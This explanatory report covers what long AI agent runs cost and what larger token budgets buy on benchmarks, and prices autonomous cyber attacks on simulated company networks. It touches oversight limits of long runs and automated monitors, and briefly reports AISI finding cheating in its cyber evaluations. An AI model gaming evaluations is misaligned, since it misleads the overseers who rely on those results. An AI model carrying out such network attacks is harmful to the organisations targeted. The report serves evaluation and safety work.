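# Long-running, compute-heavy AI models and what they change for misuse, monitoring and human oversight

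## What makes a model's run long, slow and expensive

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. People first used these models to answer questions, and now also give them whole jobs, such as repairing software or proving a theorem. Training a model takes a great deal of computing, which its maker pays for once. Each task the trained model works on also takes computing, called test-time compute or inference compute. For years this cost very little. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course in 2026, Noam Brown puts the old cost of a ChatGPT answer at under a penny. Brown works at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

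Runs started getting longer with o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It wrote out its reasoning in text (called visible reasoning, or chain of thought) before it answered, and on hard problems it tended to do better the more it wrote. Since then, companies have let their models write for longer, and some models now work alone for hours, days or weeks. This affects how much misuse costs, whether anyone can monitor the work, and what a human supervisor can still decide.

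### Tokens, tools and memory

Models read and write in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Companies set prices per million tokens and charge more for what the model writes (output) than for what it reads (input). Whoever sets up a task can also set a token budget, the most tokens the model may use on one attempt before the software stops it.

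An agent is a model with tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a fairly simple version from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in which each agent has a file editor and a shell, a program for typing commands to a computer. The model works in a loop, reasoning about what to do next and writing a command. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result, such as an error message, to a record that the model reads before writing its next command. One continuous attempt, with all the reasoning, actions and results in order, is called a run, or trajectory.

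The record grows with every step, but a model can only take in as much at once as its context window holds. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1.05 million tokens, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). When a run would outgrow the window, the model writes a summary of the work so far, and the software drops the old record and continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and it can work remarkably well. Testers at Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the previous Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread, more than a thousand windows' worth. However, the model cannot recover a detail that it neither summarised nor saved in a file.

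### Three lengths

The length of a run can mean the time it takes by the clock, the number of tokens it uses, or the time a skilled person would need for the same task. Human time is also used in a common measure of ability called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a ten-hour time horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that would take a skilled person ten hours.

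A run's length, speed and cost can change by very different amounts, as work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Mathematicians have long wanted to formalise Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete version, which a researcher and dozens of agents produced in 11 days with about 6 billion output tokens. Martin reports that when Anthropic repeated the exercise two months later with 1,000 agents and a newer model, it took 28.7 hours and a third of the tokens.

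For the human time there is only a rough guide. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a project to formalise the theorem by a more modern route, and compared the two efforts in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog. Buzzard had £1 million and five years, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s. (The grant covers other work too, so five years is neither a floor nor a ceiling.)

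One run took 11 days and used 6 billion tokens, while the other, with far more agents, took 28.7 hours and used 2 billion. The savings shouldn't be credited to the extra agents, because Anthropic gave the 1,000-agent team 47 lemmas (smaller results on the way to the theorem) that the 11-day run had already proved, plus a list of milestones to aim for. The equivalent human effort is some number of years that nobody has measured.

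### Why serial work is slow and parallel work costs more

A model writes each token based on all the tokens before it, so work on a single thread has to be done in order, and its speed depends on how fast the model writes. Latent.Space measured GPT-6 Astra at 33 tokens a second. At that rate, one agent would need almost six years to write the 6 billion tokens of the 11-day run.

Paying more can speed up a single agent, but only to a point. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. Saving more time than that means spending the budget on several agents running in parallel.

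The simplest parallel method is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Brown's example is Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, whose score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with this method. The gain flattened out before 100 samples. The attempts can't build on one another, so they repeat much of the same work. Brown concludes that such methods have lower latency (the wait for an answer) but use computing less efficiently.

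A team of agents can avoid some of that waste by dividing the job, but then it has to coordinate. Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat failed, Martin writes, because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs also ran out of memory, disk or processor time and had to stop or restart. The 1,000-agent team avoided these problems by giving each agent its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and using a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. Unlike many jobs, a formal proof also splits into lemmas that a computer can check one at a time, which makes it unusually well suited to a team.

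### From seconds to weeks

According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its 2025 successor o3 for minutes, and the experimental OpenAI model that reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Today, Brown says, "scaffolds operate over days/weeks". A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools, stored notes and next instructions. If o1 took ten seconds over a problem, a week-long run is about 60,000 times as long, an increase that took roughly two years.

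Brown, an employee of the company that built the models, gave these units of time on a slide. They show the upper end of what is possible, not averages. The days and weeks describe a model working with its scaffold, while the earlier entries describe a model thinking about one problem. Typical sessions are much shorter, as the measurements of Claude Code users in a later section show.

### What a long run costs

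OpenAI and Anthropic both cut the price of their leading models by a fifth in November 2026. The table gives the list prices in dollars per million tokens, from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) and from Anthropic.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 |
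| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |

An agent re-reads its record at every step, so the cost of a long run depends a good deal on a less prominent price, the one for cached input. This is text that a company's computers have recently processed and stored, and companies charge less for it. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $1 for the previous model. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, called this "great news for longer running agentic sessions".

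Suppose one agent works on GPT-6.2 Astra for 24 hours, writing without a pause at 33 tokens a second (the speed of the older Astra) in steps of 1,000 tokens. Its record averages 100,000 tokens, all of them cached, and each step brings 2,000 new tokens to read. The day then has about 2,850 steps. Each step costs 4 cents for output, 4 cents for re-reading the record and 1.6 cents for reading new text, which comes to about $270 a day, or $1,900 a week. With a record of 500,000 tokens at the same rates, the day would cost about $730. Without the cache discount, it would cost about $2,400 even with the 100,000-token record.

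Real jobs can cost less, presumably because agents spend a lot of time waiting for other programs to finish. Latent.Space paid about $100 over two days for work the testers would otherwise have given to a junior engineer.

Most people with a credit card can afford to run a single agent for a week, but not a thousand agents for a day. At list price, the 2 billion output tokens of the 1,000-agent run would cost about $80,000 for little more than a day's work. The output of the 11-day run would cost about $300,000 at the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1, the public model closest to the one used in the run. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The output alone would have cost less than that, but reading input and failed attempts added to the cost.

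### Are newer models slower?

Newer models often finish a given task faster than older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and needed about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations of waiting time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes.

GPT-6.2 continued in that direction. OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*, from the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网, the new Astra scored 6.2 points more than the old one on GDPval v2, a test of professional work, with 22% fewer output tokens. The legal software company Harvey, quoted by Newsroom America, saw a 34.5% drop in output tokens while the model completed more than three times as many tasks.

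Data in micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), from a leaderboard where models compete at the same real tasks, confirm that the 6.2 models reason much less than their opponents, while their predecessors reasoned about a normal amount. micjm attributes the change to OpenAI tuning the models to save money. That may well be right, but the models didn't necessarily get worse at hard work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first among the recent models tested, scoring 19.3% on 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design and finance.

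The saving may also disappear at the top setting. OpenAI lets users choose how much effort a model puts into its reasoning, and Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle at several of these settings. At "high", the new Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents and the old one's cost 18.37 cents. After allowing for the price cut, the new model used about a fifth fewer tokens. At "max", the new Astra's drawing cost 88.71 cents and the old one's cost 63.21 cents, which means roughly 75% more tokens after the same adjustment. One drawing per setting is weak evidence, but the results fit a model that uses fewer tokens by default and can use more when a user asks.

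The amount of compute that people can usefully apply to a hard task has therefore grown. Minerva's gains levelled off before 100 samples, while the Fermat agents used 6 billion tokens to produce a finished proof. On everyday work the extra compute is mostly wasted, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Anthropic's most expensive public model only for difficult, complex or long tasks. How far success keeps rising with more compute varies by task, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has measured this on several benchmarks.

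### Misuse, monitoring and oversight

Whether any of this is dangerous depends on the threat model, a description of the harm one wants to prevent, who or what might cause it, with what means, and by what route. In misuse, a person directs a model towards a harmful end, so the danger depends on how much success costs and who can afford it. A test that stops a model after a few dollars' worth of tokens is weak evidence of what an attacker could do by spending thousands.

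Monitoring and human oversight mostly concern a different threat, an agent that does something its user never wanted, perhaps days into a run. Long runs can produce too much output for a person to read in time to catch this. Reading the output of the 11-day Fermat run at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take about 34 years. In the 1,000-agent run, Anthropic relied on automatic checks instead. Martin describes one that screened every command and file edit before it took effect and another that reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

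Long runs raise the question of what a supervisor can still decide after a model has worked for hours without them. Willison relays an example from the developer Theo Browne, who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new video game level. Two hours in, the model stopped for Browne to choose which of two video files one of its internal reviewers should write to, though he had never heard of either file.

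## What larger token budgets buy on seven benchmarks

A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or it may just have run out of tokens. You can't tell which from most published scores, because the testers used only one token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI raised the budgets on seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and recorded how the results changed.

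On five of the benchmarks, they ran six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. These came out between May 2025 and March 2026. For the other two, which test hacking skills, they reused AISI's earlier results, bringing the total to 12 models. All 12 are older than the models priced in the previous section.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token budget per run |
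|---|---|---:|---:|
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench | Hard medical questions, marked against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Self-contained hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million |
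| The Last Ones | A simulated attack on a company network | 1 | 100 million |

These budgets look so large because they count everything a model reads and writes. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 steps used about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 a step, most of which must be cheap re-reading of the run's record. In the previous section's 24-hour example, a million tokens of all kinds cost about 92 cents on average, so a run of 10 million tokens would cost roughly $9 and one of 100 million roughly $92.

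Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without it, except that the hacking runs all used feedback. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. Without it, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a second model ended the run after three or more equivalent answers in a row. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept the scaffold simple, so the scores are a lower bound on what models could achieve with a more elaborate one.

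### The capability curve

A capability curve plots a model's success rate against its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compute it like this:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the best score run i reaches, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. On most benchmarks, sᵢ is 1 if the run solves the task and 0 if it fails. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if the run reached its best score within a budget of t tokens, and 0 otherwise.

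Suppose a model makes five runs at a task, each with a budget of 10 million tokens. Three runs succeed, after 400,000, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and the other two fail. The success rate is then 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 3 million and 60% for 10 million. A tester who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would have published a score of 20%.

A curve built this way can never go down, because a run keeps credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. This overstates how well models perform without feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then made them worse. Rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

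The team counted a curve as having reached a plateau if its gain over the last doubling of the token budget, converted to percentage points per tenfold increase, was below 1 point. This sets a very low bar for "still rising", since the last doubling only has to add 0.3 percentage points. Two additional successes during that doubling would be enough on TerminalBench, where each model made 430 runs per condition, and one would be enough on FrontierMath, with 60 runs.

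All six models met this criterion on TerminalBench, as did all ten on the Cyber CTFs. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models plateaued early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, every model had plateaued by 16,000 tokens.

### How much the extra tokens bought

The next table compares each test budget with the largest budget that testers usually allow. The last column gives the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget.

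| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

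McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets beyond the usual level would add little to scores on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but TerminalBench scores rose 1.3 points with only 37% more tokens, which is nearly as steep a gain as on FrontierMath. Nobody has measured whether that rate would hold over a full tenfold increase, and the gain varied a lot between models (plus or minus 1 point).

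The FrontierMath figure is also shaky. With 12 problems, each one is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems.

A month later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the gain on the same two software benchmarks at about 25%. The two results don't conflict, because AISI was now comparing 1 million tokens with 10 million, while McFadyen and colleagues started at 7.3 million and 16 million, after most of the climb. (AISI doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. A rise from 50% to 62.5% and one from 50% to 75% would both fit.)

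The lower starting point is arguably closer to how people use these benchmarks. The 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench correspond to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. Some tests on SWE-Bench Pro stop a model after 50 steps, or about 473,000 tokens. Readers often can't tell what the limit was. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores on the five main benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

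On the hacking exercises, AISI found that the models solved about 8% of tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. Anyone testing at 2 or 3 million tokens would have concluded that the models couldn't do these tasks.

### Why some benchmarks flatten

AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. The FrontierMath results fit this quite well. Models could use code to test their calculations, and gained almost as much without feedback (11.4 points) as with it (11.9 points). On Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools, they gained 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it.

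Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is closer to persistent guessing. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't work through the options, but a model that learns its answer is wrong can still try another. Models needed 12 or 13 answers to get 90% of the benefit of resubmitting. An attacker testing a program can often get that kind of feedback from the program itself, but someone asking a hard medical question usually has no way to get it.

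Models also stopped long before their tokens ran out. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs used up the budget. So a plateau often means that this model, with this scaffold, had stopped producing new answers. A different scaffold might lead to further gains, as McFadyen and colleagues say about HealthBench.

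### What newer models do with the same budget

A newer model can score higher by solving tasks that older models never solved, by solving the same tasks more often, or by needing fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solve it, so a single lucky success does not count. Reliability is the share of runs that solve such a task, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

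Reach improved with each generation on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which leaves out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The biggest improvements came on FrontierMath and the hacking exercises, mostly on harder problems. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, where newer models used fewer output tokens, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

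Better reliability can make success much cheaper even if the price of a run stays the same. Each success costs a quarter as much with a model that solves a task in four runs out of five as with one that solves it in one run out of five. However, these are averages, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### One long run or ten short ones

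Someone with 10 million tokens can use them on one run or on ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two options at each benchmark's full budget, counting the ten runs as a success if any solved the task.

Ten short runs beat one long run by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. The advantage was 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, splitting the tokens across runs lowered scores on those last three benchmarks, because each run ended before the model had made meaningful progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting began to raise scores only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens.

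The large gains are hard to achieve in practice because somebody has to recognise the one good answer among ten. That is easy when a program either works or doesn't, but much harder with medical advice.

Newer models also gain less from splitting a token budget across several runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. If that continues, the best way to use a large budget on hard problems will increasingly be to let one agent work for a long time.

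### Time horizons depend on the budget too

A model's time horizon depends on its token budget. On its hacking exercises, AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Progress also appears faster with a larger budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times, read from AISI's chart, of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. If the trend lasted a year, a horizon that doubles every 50 days would grow almost 160-fold, compared with about 24-fold for one that doubles every 80 days.

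The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, though, because the longest exercise in the set takes an expert only 12 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six exercises take eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with 2.5 million tokens. AISI also reported there that, without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later 14-hour estimate comes from a statistical fit that can produce a figure even when success rates are that high. There is good evidence that a larger token budget lengthens the horizon, but not for the exact amount.

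METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the same trouble with its better-known horizons for software work, which use a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then, METR's tasks had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon estimates in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about one human working week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports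 that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

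Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Tokens per hour of human work

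Longer tasks take more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. To measure this, AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking exercises, and noted the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens = c × (human time)ᵇ

AISI estimates that the exponent b is about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

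AISI illustrates the relationship with a one-minute task that uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task that uses millions, and a week of work that uses billions. These figures rise much faster than the exponent implies, as the table shows for a 40-hour week.

| Increase in human time | Tokens at b = 0.7 | Tokens at b = 1.0 | AISI's illustration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute to 1 hour (60×) | 18× | 60× | about 1,000× |
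| 1 hour to 1 week (40×) | 13× | 40× | about 1,000× |
| 1 minute to 1 week (2,400×) | 230× | 2,400× | about 1,000,000× |

Matching the illustration would take an exponent of about 1.8. "Thousands" and "billions" are imprecise, but even with an exponent of 1, a week of work would reach a billion tokens only if a one-minute task used more than 400,000.

The Last Ones gives a rough check on AISI's illustration. It would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If tokens increase in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1), that works out to 25,000 tokens for a one-minute task, 1.5 million for an hour and 60 million for a 40-hour week. The first two figures agree with AISI's, but the third is at least 16 times lower.

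The fitted exponent could be too low. A task that no agent solved within its budget has no token count, so the long tasks that need the most tokens are missing from the data. Using the successful run with the fewest tokens also favours lucky runs. The time horizons also suggest a higher exponent, because 20 times the tokens extended the horizon only sevenfold, which would correspond to an exponent of about 1.5. But the horizons measure reliable success, while the fit uses the successful run with the fewest tokens, and the sevenfold figure depends on the extrapolated 14 hours. In July AISI listed the full analysis as forthcoming, so for now the estimate of billions of tokens is best treated as a loose illustration.

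### Rebuilding whole programs

Some work does use tokens on that scale. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, a model has to recreate an entire program without access to its source code. The model can run the original to compare outputs and can test its own version any number of times. To succeed, the new program must match the original exactly on every test, including some that are hidden from the model.

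Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions of gotree failed one test out of 2,001, so they don't quite count as solutions. Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

That longer run must have ended without a full solution, because no model had solved any of the largest programs when Epoch AI launched the benchmark in June 2026. Opus 4.7 led with 56% overall, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. When models failed, they typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

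Epoch AI allowed most attempts up to 1 billion tokens in its original experiments, and its current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. Many other coding benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10, less than an hour of the gotree run cost.

The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training, since the code is public. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember, but it can't rule out that memory helped. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that these programs are mostly collections of small standard functions, which a model can write one by one. That seems fair for some of the programs, and it would mean that MirrorCode is better evidence of how much work a model can do when the goal is exact and the job divides easily than of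 how it would cope with a vague goal.

### When agents stop and people don't

On open-ended problems, people can still get more out of extra time than AI agents can. Mang et al. (2026) compared agents with human contestants on a two-week programming contest from 2022, a geometric puzzle with no known best solution, so entrants could keep improving their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five 24-hour attempts. Like the human contestants, they could submit programs, see their scores and try again.

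The agents improved quickly for a few hours and had levelled off by the end of the day. The top humans started more slowly, but kept improving for days and finished far ahead.

Mang and colleagues also asked whether the agents were doing better than they would by repeatedly starting over. If every attempt is an independent draw, the best of *a* attempts beats the best of *b* attempts with probability a/(a + b). The best of ten times as many attempts would therefore win 10 times out of 11, and each further tenfold increase would raise the Elo rating, a measure used to rank chess players, by the same amount. By the end of the 24 hours, the agents were improving more slowly than this. The humans were improving faster, presumably because they were learning about the puzzle.

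This was one contest, and the human group included only top finishers, a selection that favours people who improved late. The agents also never ran for the full two weeks, which Mang attributes to cost. A single 24-hour run already used around 100 million tokens, so a two-week run would use about 1.4 billion.

Some agents level off much sooner than others. In *AREX-2* (2026), an agent of the same name had five hours for each of 188 programming problems. Its average score rose from 65.9 after two hours to 70.7 after five, and 2.2 of those 4.8 points came in the final hour. On the same problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours, at 44.7. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits progress on long tasks with an S-shaped curve over the logarithm of time, which eventually flattens. When it flattens depends on the agent as well as the task, so a plateau measured on last year's models is a poor guide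 to where the next models will level off.

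## What a successful attack costs on simulated networks

Most hacking exercises test one skill at a time, but an attack on a company takes many steps in a row, and a model that gets stuck halfway achieves nothing. To test whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. The testers also record what each run costs, so the results give a rough price for an attack.

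### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a small company network with about 20 computers. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. In its first paper on the simulation, AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours, but the current estimate is 20 hours.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the person running the model. For Opus 4.6, a 59% gain would mean about 16 steps instead of 10. The best run by any model completed 22 steps.

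AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, close to the previous section's estimate of $92. So an attacker using Opus 4.6 would have paid ten times as much for perhaps six more steps, and still wouldn't have reached the database.

Newer models have completed the range, starting with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested jointly with AISI, reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the range by July. The best of them succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 1 of 10.

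The previous section's minimum of 30 million tokens for a complete run would cost about $25 at the Opus price. The models that finished may well cost more per token than Opus, so $25 is only a rough estimate of the minimum.

The Last Ones is also an easy target. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately left a route to the database. CAISI notes that nobody defends the network and that setting off an alarm has no consequences. Some successes may not be genuine, since AISI reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

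### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and expected it to remain unsolved for some time. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones, which GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to finishing on average, according to The Decoder.

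The next table gives the median time and cost of a solution, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Constantin's headline figure of five hours comes from the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took three times as long and cost over three times as much.

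Lower prices probably explain some of the fall from $429 to $168. After OpenAI's November price cuts, the older model's tokens would cost about $170 to $340 at list prices, depending on how many were cached. But the newer model also finished in just over a third of the time, which suggests it needed less work.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route, so the models had to find their own way in. Its design also follows many standard security practices. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

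AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, so $168 is the price of the computing alone and assumes that the model doesn't refuse.

AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a network that a model solves every time can't show how much more the model could do. Other tests have found limits. In September, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in all of the simulated network attacks but never against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on exercises in avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

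### Cost per success

When most runs fail, the price of one run is a poor measure of what a successful attack costs. Irregular proposed a more useful figure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If ten runs cost $85 each, the cost per success is about $142 when six succeed and $850 when only one does.

AISI and Irregular ran separate hacking exercises with unusually large budgets and jointly published the results in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI limited each run to 50 million tokens, and its runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The average is low for that many tokens, presumably because many runs ended early once the model had solved the exercise. Irregular instead limited each run to 1,000 turns, and its runs cost from under $1 for easier exercises to nearly $100 for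 a few of the hardest.

The cost per success should fall and then rise as the budget grows. If the budget is too small, almost every run fails, so the few successes are expensive. If it is too large, the attacker keeps paying for runs in which the model made a fatal mistake long ago. Both organisations found this dip on difficult exercises.

In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 and every run uses its whole token budget.

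| | 2 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of one run | $2 | $50 |
| Success rate | 5% | 30% |
| Cost per success | $40 | $167 |
| Chance of at least one success for $50 | 72% | 30% |

The short runs cost much less per success in this example. Doubling a budget lowers the cost per success only if it more than doubles the success rate, and here 25 times the tokens give only six times the success rate. In practice a run stops when it succeeds, which would reduce the long runs' cost per success from $167 to around $130, still far above the short runs' $40.

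However, the table is based on the assumption that a 5% success rate means a 5% chance on every attempt. It could also mean that the model always breaks into 5% of targets within 2 million tokens and never breaks into the others. Repeating a short attempt would then waste money. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and differs from target to target.

Short attempts don't work on a long chain of steps. At the same price of $1 per million tokens, five hundred runs of 2 million tokens on The Last Ones would cost $1,000, and on AISI's evidence none would finish. Runs of 100 million tokens would cost about $333 per success at GPT-5.5's success rate of 3 in 10. Short attempts also fail on the roughly 8% of AISI's separate exercises that models solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens.

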